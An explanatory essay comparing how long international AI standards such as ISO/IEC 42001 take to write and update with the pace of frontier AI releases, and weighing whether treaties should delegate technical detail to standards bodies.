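# The speed of international technical standard-setting compared with frontier AI release cycles

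## How technical standards are made and why treaties refer to them

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage artificial intelligence (AI), took a little over three years to write. Its project plan was approved in October 2020, according to the joint committee for information technology of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and the standard was published on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The most capable AI model changes much more often. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability, counted 17 models that took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Excluding changes at the top that fall within the index's margin of error would lengthen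 several of the leads moderately, but they would still be far shorter than three years.

The gap in speed matters to governments because they often write a general duty into a law or treaty and leave the technical detail to a standard, which somebody else must then write and keep up to date.

### What a technical standard is and who writes it

A technical standard is a document in which interested parties agree on specifications or procedures, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, the layout of a file or the steps of a safety test. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) quotes ISO's definition of a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". Standards are voluntary by default, but one can become binding when a customer requires compliance in a contract or a legislator cites the standard in a law.

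Several kinds of standards body work on AI:

- ISO and IEC are private organisations that bring together one national member from each country. They sell most of their standards and depend partly on the income.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) belongs to the United Nations system. Fort reports criticism that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that some large US companies have dropped out.
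- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with its own standards arm. Its participants come disproportionately from the United States.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They write standards to support EU law, among them the standards for the EU AI Act.
- Industry consortia are groups of firms that write specifications for their own sector, without going through national members.

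Fort treats ISO and IEC as the most active and best established of these in AI, and most of what follows concerns their procedure.

### SC 42, the committee for artificial intelligence

ISO and IEC share their work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists 47 national bodies, more than 4,500 experts and more than 500 standards in development. At a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 resolved to set up a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The management boards of ISO and IEC considered the proposal that November, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. Wael William Diab, from the United States, became its chair, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat.

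In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members for SC 42, with six published standards and 22 in development. By November 2024, the convenors of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and SAC for China. Each country has one vote, whatever its size or the size of its AI industry. If a country has separate member bodies in ISO and IEC, they must send a single delegation. Participating members, or P-members, must vote and contribute to meetings. Observing members, or O-members, receive the documents and may comment.

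This arrangement leaves companies without a vote of their own. A firm that builds frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability when released) takes part mainly by having a national body appoint its staff as experts and by trying to influence that body's position. Outside organisations can join as liaisons. SC 42's liaisons include the European Commission, the ITU, the IEEE, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Liaisons can send people to working groups, and the more closely involved ones can propose new work, but none can vote.

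### The stages from proposal to publication

The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first common set of rules for the technical work of both organisations. Under these rules, a standard passes through up to seven stages.

1. The preliminary stage is optional. A committee registers a preliminary work item when it wants to study a subject, for example an emerging technology that has not yet matured, before committing itself to a standard. Some of these items lead to no project at all. SC 42 also did groundwork on ISO/IEC 42001 before the project existed: it set up an advisory group in October 2019 and approved a justification study in April 2020. Groundwork of this kind does not count towards a standard's development time, which runs from approval of the project to publication.

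2. At the proposal stage a national body, the committee's secretariat, a liaison organisation or one of a few other parties submits a new work item proposal. The P-members of the committee vote on it. The project goes ahead if two thirds of those voting approve and at least five of them (four in a small committee) promise to nominate experts.

3. At the preparatory stage a working group of experts writes the working draft under a project leader. National bodies appoint these experts, who then act in a personal capacity and not as delegates. The group redrafts until its members reach consensus.

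4. At the committee stage the P-members and O-members receive a committee draft and send comments, and the committee has to respond to every one. Further drafts may follow. The chair decides when consensus exists, which in ISO and IEC means general agreement without sustained opposition to substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous. An objector has a right to a hearing but no veto.

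5. At the enquiry stage the vote widens to every national body, including those that took no part in the committee. They vote on the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard. ISO describes how its members circulate this text at home and build their national vote on the comments they receive. In the case of ISO/IEC 42001, the British body took public comments until 2 January 2023, as a notice on the AI Standards Hub shows. The draft passes if two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

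6. At the approval stage every national body votes once more, on the final draft, under the same two thresholds. Nobody may change the technical content by now. If the final draft fails, the committee can rework it, publish it as a lesser kind of document or cancel the project. An enquiry draft that passes without technical changes skips this stage.

7. At the publication stage the central office corrects any remaining errors and issues the standard.

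Most of these steps have their own deadlines and ballot periods. A committee may decide to revise a standard at any time, but the revision then goes back to the working draft and through the stages that follow it. The procedure therefore affects how quickly a committee can remove an outdated requirement as well as how quickly it can add a new one.

### International Standards and the lighter documents

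Some ISO and IEC documents skip parts of this process. Committees can choose among four main types of document, which differ in how much agreement they need and whether they may contain requirements.

| Document | When a committee uses it | Vote needed to publish | May contain requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The normal product of a committee | Two thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes |
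| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard has failed | Two thirds of P-members voting | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The market has an urgent need, or the committee wants to adopt an outside organisation's document | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes |
| Technical Report (TR) | The committee wants to publish information, such as a survey or the reasons behind a standard | Simple majority of P-members voting | No |

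The lighter documents save time mainly by skipping the enquiry stage, so countries outside the committee never vote on them. A PAS can also last no more than six years before it must either become another type of document or lapse. ISO and IEC allow competing PAS on the same subject, which suits a market that is still trying out solutions but is less convenient for a legislator who wants a single text to cite.

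### Making products work together and limiting harm

Technical standards serve different purposes. Fort, following a classification by Ostmann and Thomas, lists foundational and terminology standards, process and management standards, measurement standards, product testing and performance standards, and interface and networking standards. The most important distinction for speed is between standards that make products work together and standards that limit harm.

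An interoperability standard, such as a plug specification or a network protocol, solves a coordination problem. Almost any sensible plug will do if everybody uses the same one. Firms have a commercial reason to agree on a standard and then comply with it, because a product that does not connect is hard to sell, so the standard needs little enforcement. It can also outlast many generations of products, since a new device can use an old plug.

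When a standard limits harm, for example by setting a safety threshold or requiring a test, the firm bears the cost of compliance while much of the benefit goes to other people, so adoption usually depends on a law, an insurer or a demanding customer. Agreement is also harder to reach, because the parties have to settle how much risk is acceptable as well as what is technically sound. Even universal compliance does not help if the committee sets a limit too loosely or chooses a test that fails to detect the danger. A test that was adequate can also become inadequate when a more capable model is developed.

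Fort therefore recommends a globally inclusive body such as SC 42 for interface standards, which benefit from the widest possible participation, and a smaller group of like-minded countries for frontier model safety thresholds, which depend on a shared view of how much risk is acceptable. Fort also asks whether the science behind a proposed standard is mature enough to support it. Fort finds that by 2024 standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and had recently turned to process and management, and that more work was needed on testing and interfaces.

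ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation must work rather than what a product must achieve. It is meant to limit harm, but it sets no ceiling on what a given model may do. This probably helps the standard remain applicable when models change, but a regulator learns less from it about the safety of any one model.

### Why treaties refer to standards

To amend a treaty, states must usually negotiate again and, in many cases, ratify the result at home. Negotiators therefore have good reason to keep figures, test methods and technical definitions out of the treaty text and leave them to standards bodies. These bodies already have the engineers for this work, and firms in many countries may already follow their standards.

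International trade law gives a further reason, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives international standards a special status. The committee that administers the agreement has adopted six principles for judging which standards qualify: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC state that their procedures exist to safeguard these principles, so it is hard to dismiss the slow parts as mere bureaucracy. A body that gave up open comment and consensus to publish sooner might lose the standing that makes its documents attractive to treaty drafters.

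The pacing problem is the tendency of law and other rules to change more slowly than the technology they govern. It is severe for treaties because a single reluctant state can delay an amendment or decline to be bound by it. Fort considers slow standard-setting a particular difficulty in AI, where progress is rapid.

Views differ on whether treaties avoid the pacing problem by leaving technical detail to standards bodies. One view is that they do, because specialists can revise a standard without reopening the treaty. Another is that the delay only moves to committees that need years to agree, and to the legal step that may be needed before a new edition applies under the treaty. A third is that standards bodies should handle only matters on which knowledge and practice have settled, such as terms and established methods of measurement, while faster institutions handle the rest.

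## The view that standards bodies relieve treaties of technical detail

Supporters of delegation argue that treaty amendments are hard to negotiate and ratify, and that the technical parts of an AI treaty, such as numerical thresholds and test methods, are likely to go out of date well before the general duties do. A duty to test a dangerous model before release could stand for decades, but a test designed for today's models may miss what a later model can do. Supporters therefore want negotiators to write the duties into the treaty and leave the technical detail to a standards body, which can revise its documents without ratification. This works only if the treaty lets new editions of the standard take effect automatically.

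### How long a formal amendment can take

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was slow to amend. On 8 December 2012, its parties adopted the Doha Amendment to create a second commitment period for emissions, from 2013 to 2020. Under the rule restated in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), the amendment would take effect 90 days after three quarters of the parties had sent in their acceptances, and only for the parties that had accepted it. The UNFCCC, the UN's climate change body, put the number of acceptances needed at 144.

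IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications* reported that 95 parties had ratified the amendment by December 2017, five years after the meeting in Doha. Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline for acceptances to count, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern.

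This example is close to a worst case. It concerns a political bargain about emissions, which no treaty would delegate to a standards body, and some governments may have delayed because they disliked the bargain or saw little to gain from hurrying. It shows that a treaty with this kind of amendment rule can fall years behind its own timetable after the parties have agreed on the text, but it can't be used to estimate how long a technical correction would take.

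### Thresholds that need frequent revision

Proposals for AI treaties already contain figures that would age quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

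Negotiators would have to revisit whatever threshold they chose, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model. Over time, developers could train models as capable as those the threshold once covered while staying below it. One proposal in the review, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computation thresholds as a regulatory tool, think revision may be necessary as often as every couple of months. An amendment procedure like Kyoto's would be too slow for either timetable.

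The same evidence doesn't settle who should do the revising. Miotti and Wasil assign the job to the treaty's own parties. The EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and a vetoed California bill all assigned it to a government office. A government that wants to avoid repeated ratification could follow any of these models, so supporters of standards bodies need another reason to prefer ISO or IEC.

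### Cihon's early case for AI standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, offered several such reasons. Cihon was concerned that countries might weaken their rules to compete for AI business, and he looked for existing institutions that could spread safety practices across borders. He argued that experts have more influence in standards bodies than in legislatures, that the consensus procedure can settle technical disagreements, and that governments, large customers and trade rules then spread the finished standard abroad. He did not base his argument on the difficulty of amending treaties.

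Cihon also pointed out that ISO and IEEE have procedures for updating their standards as the state of the art advances. Treaties have relied on such standards before. The International Maritime Organization's convention on the safety of life at sea, for example, refers to ISO product standards.

Cihon suggested two standards for AI. The first would require researchers to complete a checklist before starting a project, recording a precise specification of the system, the measures taken to make it robust and the methods for checking that it behaves as intended. Later versions could add certification and the monitoring of high-risk projects. The second would set a consistent way to assess AI systems' capabilities, which states could then use in an agreement, much as ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris Agreement. Cihon cautioned that a standard for measuring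 capabilities could not precede the fundamental research.

Cihon made the argument about time more directly in a post that July for United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* blog. He wrote that a standard normally takes no more than four years from the start of work to publication, and that faster procedures exist. The OECD's principles on data privacy, by contrast, took nearly 40 years to acquire real force. This comparison favors standards because it measures the time to publish a standard against the time to enforce the principles. Years may also pass before a law or a customer requires a published standard.

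### Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade

Trade law gives supporters a reason to choose an international standards body over a new agency. Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which the agreement defines as mandatory requirements for products. A member country that needs one must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis if that standard exists or is about to be completed.

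A country may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for example because of fundamental climatic or geographical factors or fundamental technological problems. A government could presumably invoke this exception against an AI test that no longer detected a known danger in newer models. The outdated standard would then constrain national law less, although the government might have to defend its position in a dispute.

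Article 2.4 therefore gives a standard some legal weight in every WTO member, even if no AI treaty exists. Cihon notes that a new standard can expose older national laws to challenge as well. It cannot force a country to regulate, however, and he lists further limits:

- The agreement covers products and the processes related to them, which leaves out standards for fundamental AI research.
- Scholars disagree about whether it applies to digital goods at all. On one reading, WTO rules treat these as services, which the agreement does not cover.
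- Governments can act on their own in urgent cases of safety, health, environmental protection or national security, provided they notify the WTO immediately and justify the measure.
- Few cases reach a formal dispute. Cihon cites WTO figures of some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns raised and six disputes.

The second limit may matter most for a frontier model that users reach over the internet. A treaty could remove the doubt by requiring its parties to follow certain standards directly.

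### What later proponents want standards to do

By 2026 some leaders of standards bodies were arguing instead that standards can go ahead where states cannot agree on a treaty. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva that July. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy secretary-general of the ITU, considered binding global frameworks practically unachievable in the current political climate. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, called international standards the most practical way for countries to begin cooperating on AI governance.

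The ITU's main contribution is a way of comparing models. In March 2025 it adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many uses). The backers are now turning it into a testing system. Philippe Metzger, secretary-general of the IEC, stressed the commercial benefits of international standards, such as credibility, market access and easier financing, but conceded that consensus had become much harder to reach.

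These officials have an interest in the standing of their own organisations, and their claim is weaker than the original argument. Without a treaty, there is no international duty for the standard to fill in, and firms adopt it when a market or a national government gives them a reason. The choice of a benchmark is not purely technical either. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the evaluation work, and Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides which models count as safe.

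OpenAI would give standards a wider role. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published in September by the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory US rules that "can evolve as the technology does", limited to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Lehane also wants these laboratories to write voluntary standards together, without waiting for the government, to complement the mandatory rules. They would begin with monitoring models for behaviour that violates human intent or established boundaries.

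Lehane asks for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control, and deciding when and how development should slow or stop. He proposes no treaty and does not name a body to write these standards, although OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* notes that the company takes part in SC 42. The last of these matters goes well beyond technical detail. Under the argument from the difficulty of amending treaties, a commitment such as a decision to stop developing a class of models would stay in the treaty itself, where states have to consent to it.

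Other proposals would attach a new institution to an international agreement. In July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a US-led forum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would establish accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules.

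Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a computation threshold above which developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues intend the structure to adapt as research advances, but government institutes would do the adapting, and unlike ISO, they can act on a single model.

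Some treaty organisations already govern standards themselves, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization for air travel. Cihon thought such a body might suit AI, and observed that it could take over standards that ISO and IEC had already written.

### Process standards and successive models

The case for delegation is stronger if some standards rarely need revision. Process standards are the most likely to last, because for each new model a developer can repeat the same steps, such as assessing risks before release and assigning responsibility for acting on the results. Cihon makes the related point that a firm that has adopted a process standard need not pay for compliance again with every version of a product.

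ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious example in AI. Developers can apply its management requirements to a model released in 2026 as easily as to the models on sale when the standard was published, so a treaty requiring such a management system would not need amending each time a more capable model came out.

Older process standards have at least spread widely. By 2017 firms in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems and advises similarly modest expectations of AI standards. A management standard can stay in use for a long time partly because it leaves the hardest judgements, such as how much risk to accept, to the organisation that follows it.

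Trade law also gives process standards less support. Article 2.4 covers only processes related to a product, and a standard for managing a whole organisation probably falls outside it. The standards that best remain applicable when models change are therefore the ones that most need the backing of a treaty or a national law.

### The objection that flexibility means vagueness

Critics can reply that such a treaty keeps up with technology by specifying very little. States would ratify a duty to follow standards whose content nobody had yet settled, and a developer could claim to comply while doing almost anything. Fort found in 2024 that people generally agreed standards were important for frontier AI safety, but that it was often unclear what they meant by "standards" or what type they needed.

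OpenAI's proposals have drawn a similar complaint. In June 2026, the company's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asked for institutions able to "update standards over time". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, responded that most of what would make the regime function "has yet to be built", and that much of the work would fall to policymakers. It also discussed what happens after a failed test. The evaluator in OpenAI's framework cannot block a model's deployment. Anthropic, a rival developer, proposed eight days later that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment. A treaty that referred only to "standards" would be compatible with either approach.

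A standards body asked to supply a reliable test would also face the same gap in knowledge as the treaty's negotiators. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to an evaluation's prompts can significantly alter its results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can yet certify a system as safe.

Supporters have a reasonable answer to part of this. Precise computation thresholds have been proposed, but they differ so widely that writing one into a treaty would give a false impression of certainty. Detail can also be added in stages. Cihon imagines a series of related standards, with one defining high-risk projects, another setting precautions for each level of risk, and others covering monitoring and certification. He cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a framework that led to firmer commitments in the Montreal Protocol. But this example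 supports the delegation argument only a little, because the Montreal Protocol was another treaty that states had to negotiate and ratify.

The answer is most convincing when the treaty itself settles what negotiators can decide without knowing what the next model will be able to do: who writes the standards, by what date, who checks compliance and what happens to a model that fails. Where nobody yet has a reliable test for a danger, the treaty would also have to specify whether developers may proceed in the meantime.

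## The view that delegation only moves the delay

Critics of delegation argue that a treaty can require developers to test dangerous models against an international standard, but the requirement has no usable content until a committee has written that standard. When the test goes out of date, the parties don't have to amend the treaty, but they must again wait for a committee that has other projects in its queue and must hold its own ballots.

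*Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies and the EU AI Act, describes standards organisations as "more agile norm-makers" that lawmakers can defer to. Critics reply that a standards body may well be more agile than a treaty conference but still much slower than the technology.

### The delay as a sum

Four lengths of time matter here:

- *A* is the amendment time, from the moment the parties see that a rule needs changing until the amendment is in force.
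- *S* is the drafting time, from the same moment until the standards body publishes a new edition.
- *R* is the recognition time, from publication until the new edition has legal effect under the treaty.
- *M* is the interval between changes in the technology that make the rule inadequate.

An update takes *A* without delegation and *S* + *R* with it, so delegation helps when *S* + *R* is less than *A*. But if *S* + *R* is greater than *M*, the rules still trail the technology, because another relevant change arrives before the update takes effect.

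*S* is longer than a standard's development time, because development time starts only when the committee approves the project. Before that, somebody has to notice the problem, write a proposal and win a vote. Fort points out that ISO and IEC react to proposals their members have approved and do not set their own agenda. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they may start earlier. If a committee left an outdated test until its usual review, the wait could be longer than the drafting.

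Suppose a treaty requires developers to run a particular test for dangerous capabilities, and a new kind of model makes the test unreliable. For illustration, let *A* be 60 months, *S* 30 months and *M* 8 months. *R* is 6 months if the parties can recognise the new edition by a simple decision, and 48 months if they have to ratify an amendment that cites it.

| Route | Time until the new test applies | Further relevant changes in the meantime |
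|---|---|---|
| The parties amend the test in the treaty | *A* = 60 months | 7 |
| A standards body revises the test and the parties recognise it by a simple decision | *S* + *R* = 30 + 6 = 36 months | 4 |
| A standards body revises the test and the parties ratify an amendment citing the new edition | *S* + *R* = 30 + 48 = 78 months | 9 |

In the second row, supporters of delegation are right that it is faster than the treaty. It saves two years, and the technology changes four times during the wait instead of seven. Critics, who compare the standards body with the technology, are also right that it is too slow, since 36 months is more than four times *M* and the test will probably be out of date again before it applies. In the third row, delegation lengthens the delay because the parties wait for the committee and then for ratification.

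The example is somewhat unfair to standards bodies, because drafters can take account of new developments while they work. If they kept changing the test until month 26, the edition would be ten months old when it took effect and would have missed only one further change. But developers would still have worked under the failing test for all 36 months, and each late addition can reopen an agreement and lengthen *S*.

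The result depends heavily on *M*, which differs from rule to rule. A rule on who in a company must sign off a release might need changing only every 48 months. The standards body, which takes 36 months, would keep up with that, but the treaty amendment would not. For the test, where *M* is 8 months, the committee would have to finish in under two months to keep up, far less time than the stages of an International Standard allow.

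A new frontier model is not always a relevant change, so release dates alone cannot determine *M*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one relevant change. Developers can now improve a model's capabilities by using more computation when it answers, so a threshold for training computation may become less effective even if nobody trains a larger model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, estimates that AI capabilities shift significantly every few months and argues that methods of evaluating systems and repairing their weaknesses have to keep pace. It treats speed as the main difficulty in writing AI standards but still considers a credible standard achievable.

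### A duty that waits for its first standard

When the first edition of a standard is late, there is no older test to fall back on, as there is when an update is late. This has already happened with the EU's AI Act, which relies on harmonised standards (European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law). The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023 and expected them by August 2025. In April 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the two bodies expected the work to run into 2026.

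EU legislators then postponed the duties themselves, from August 2026 to December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Vera Lúcia Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a provider who could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it on the new date.

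The EU delegated the technical detail and still had to amend its law, partly because the detail was late. The same problem could be worse for a treaty, since its parties might have to ratify the postponement. Negotiators could avoid this by starting the duty only once the standard exists, but then the treaty would have no effect until a slow committee finished its work.

Until a standard exists, firms have to decide what compliance means. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud when no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier writes its own account of what is adequate. If the system later harms people, a court may have little else to judge it by, and a firm's internal document would in effect define what the law requires.

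US employment law has had a gap of this kind for much longer. Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination at work, does not specify how an employer should show that a hiring test is fair. Federal agencies supplied a method for pencil-and-paper tests in 1978 but have not produced an equivalent for hiring tools based on machine learning, so *S* in the sum has not started. Just Security concludes that the problem is that no institution has written the specifications, and rejects the common explanation that technology is moving faster than law. This is a useful correction to the sum, because such a gap would persist even if AI stopped changing.

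### Who considers standards bodies too slow

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by one of the standards bodies, puts the traditional procedure at 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication and concludes that it "cannot keep pace with the rapid evolution of agentic AI models". Agentic models carry out tasks on their own, often using other software. At the time, no formal standard specified how such agents should communicate with one another or connect securely to other tools, and firms were using unofficial industry specifications.

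The ITU's admission is some evidence because it comes from a standards body, but it is based on a study from the Oxford Martin School, so it is not independent. It also includes no figure for how often agentic AI changes in ways that matter to a standard. Its range of 18 to 36 months would be too slow for any rule that needs changing more often than every 18 months.

The ITU's suggested remedy is a joint group with ISO and IEC to do preparatory work, such as developing a common classification of risks and a framework for testing in controlled conditions. By July 2026 it was launching its own group on identity and trust for AI agents. Onoe (2026), who directs the ITU's standardisation bureau, wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that "Standards need to keep pace". Preparatory work could shorten the drafting that follows, but the later approval stages would remain.

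The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report to governments in Geneva that month, IISD reported. According to The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, the panel warned that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluation, standard-setting and law. If evaluation is also behind, a faster standards committee would not solve the whole problem, because it would have no reliable test to standardise.

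Some researchers would give more of the work to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) argue that the institutes' main contribution to standards would be speed and resources. They write that standards bodies are often slow because they have to be inclusive and transparent. If the institutes worked with standards bodies, this would combine technical expertise with broad representation, but it might also slow the institutes down.

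Fort rates institutes from a small group of like-minded countries as quick to respond but with little legitimacy elsewhere. SC 42 is rated slower but more widely accepted as legitimate, and a group that included the United States and China would fall between them. These ratings are Fort's judgements, and no institute had a record of writing international standards from which to measure its speed. In 2024 the US institute had about a dozen staff, and most institutes would have needed a wider mandate to do the work.

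The institutes might shorten *S* but not *R*. *R* could even grow if countries outside the group refused to accept the institutes' standards. Fort suggests that the institutes could submit their standards to SC 42 to make them international, but this would bring back part of the committee's delay.

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) want standards bodies to shorten their cycles. They warn that large companies' specifications will otherwise continue to dominate, and that these are hard to displace once firms have built on them. Their main example is Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025 so that AI agents from different suppliers could exchange messages and tasks. Some 150 organisations adopted it despite experts' concerns about its security and privacy. Faveri and colleagues think an open standards process could have dealt with many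 of them.

They also think speed is not enough without transparency, repeated testing and visible adoption by regulators. They propose measuring progress by whether standards bodies produce technical reports and other preparatory documents within 18 months of a proposal. A Technical Report would add little to a treaty because it cannot contain requirements. The 18 months also exclude any later work on a binding standard, so rules that need changing several times a year would still lag even if standards bodies met this target.

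### The charge that delay moves to a less accountable place

Shortening the procedure can remove some of the safeguards that justify using a standards body. When CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for some of their AI Act standards, supporters thought it balanced urgency with transparency. According to the law firm CMS, critics objected that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weakened the principle of consensus.

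A more general objection underlies this dispute and would apply even to a fast committee. Parliaments can debate a treaty before ratifying it, and voters can hold governments responsible for what they agreed. A standards committee makes decisions of similar importance with much less public attention. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argues that even technical safety standards involve value choices, such as how much risk is acceptable when the facts are uncertain. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) lists several such choices that the EU's draft law left to standards bodies or to the providers themselves, including how much remaining risk is acceptable, how much testing to do and what level of accuracy is appropriate. The article's main objections are that courts have little oversight of standards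 bodies and that these bodies do not legitimately represent society.

Access to the finished text is another difficulty. The research for *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes a different way of regulating AI, included buying the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, for about $2,500. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public must have free access to standards that EU law cites as a way of showing compliance. The ruling does not bind ISO's members outside the EU.

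Supporters of standards bodies can reply that ISO and IEC consult widely and let every national body vote. In August 2024 SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing members, including Brazil, India and Rwanda, and Fort rates the legitimacy of this arrangement as high. Diplomats often negotiate treaty amendments in private, and a parliament can usually only accept or reject the result, so standards bodies compare better with treaties than critics suggest.

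This reply is persuasive about the formal rules but weaker about who can use them. ITU says that civil-society groups, smaller firms and many delegations from poorer countries are short of the money and time to take part, while staff of large technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on the work. According to *Regulatory Markets*, more open procedures would not be enough. The public had little reason to supervise standards for screw threads or steel rails, but governments now want AI standards on much more contested questions, and private bodies do not answer to the public.

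Delegating to a government department can also draw objections. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left its main terms to be defined in later regulations, which a ministry would have written without further debate in parliament. Critics complained that they could not assess a law whose actual rules did not yet exist. Just Security attributes the bill's failure in 2025 to this criticism, whereas Faveri and colleagues attribute it to the suspension of parliament. The case is therefore uncertain evidence of how strongly legislatures resist delegation. A ministry does at least answer to a minister whom parliament can question.

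The charge is strongest when a standard sets how much danger the public must accept, and much weaker when it defines terms or specifies how two systems connect. Treaty negotiators could respond by keeping decisions about acceptable risk for themselves. But a capability threshold is often both a judgement about acceptable risk and a figure that quickly becomes outdated. If the parties put it back in the treaty, each revision would again take the full amendment time *A*.

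## The view that standards bodies should keep to settled matters

A test for dangerous capabilities can go out of date within months, while the procedure around it, such as who runs the test and who acts on the result, may last for years. One view is that standards bodies should write the procedure, where practice has largely settled, and leave the tests to quicker organisations. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), argue for this division on the basis of interviews with people who write and use AI standards.

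### The interviews

Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, both at Oxford, held 50 semi-structured interviews, which have set topics but allow follow-up questions. They deliberately chose people with differing positions: experts active in ISO and similar bodies, people from competing organisations such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and industry. People who write standards know the procedure best, but they also have an interest in their own organisation getting the work. Interviews were necessary because many standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a document, and no public dataset records which firms have adopted it.

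The questions covered existing AI standards, how far they apply to advanced AI, and whether standards bodies are the right organisations to fill the gaps. For the paper's case study, Roberts and Ziosi chose harmful bias in large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in text) because fairness is a complex problem with a relatively mature policy debate.

The study collects insiders' opinions about what slows a committee down and does not measure how long any committee took. It also covers only one case, fairness, which the two researchers do not claim is representative. That case may make standards bodies look worse than they are, because people disagree about what fairness means. It may also make them look better than they are, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities are newer than methods for measuring bias. ISO supported the research with a grant,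 but a sponsor would be unlikely to want its conclusion, that ISO should leave the newest problems to others.

### What the interviewees found difficult

Interviewees generally thought that international standards could help make language models fairer, and that governments and industry respect standards bodies. Interviewees also described four problems.

Few firms adopt the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, and Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Infosys have all obtained certification. Interviewees said that other AI standards compete with similar documents from industry groups and government institutes, and that the number of options was overwhelming. Certifying a language model is also awkward because the developer keeps changing it, so a certificate could soon lose its value. Some thought it would make more sense to certify the organisation. A law requiring a standard would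 raise adoption, but a standards body cannot impose one by itself.

Fairness also involves moral and political choices, whereas standards committees are supposed to settle disagreements on technical grounds. One interviewee cited the US four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The interviewee said that deploying a system that followed such a standard would be illegal in the United Kingdom. ISO and IEC have partly avoided the problem in their technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, which treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

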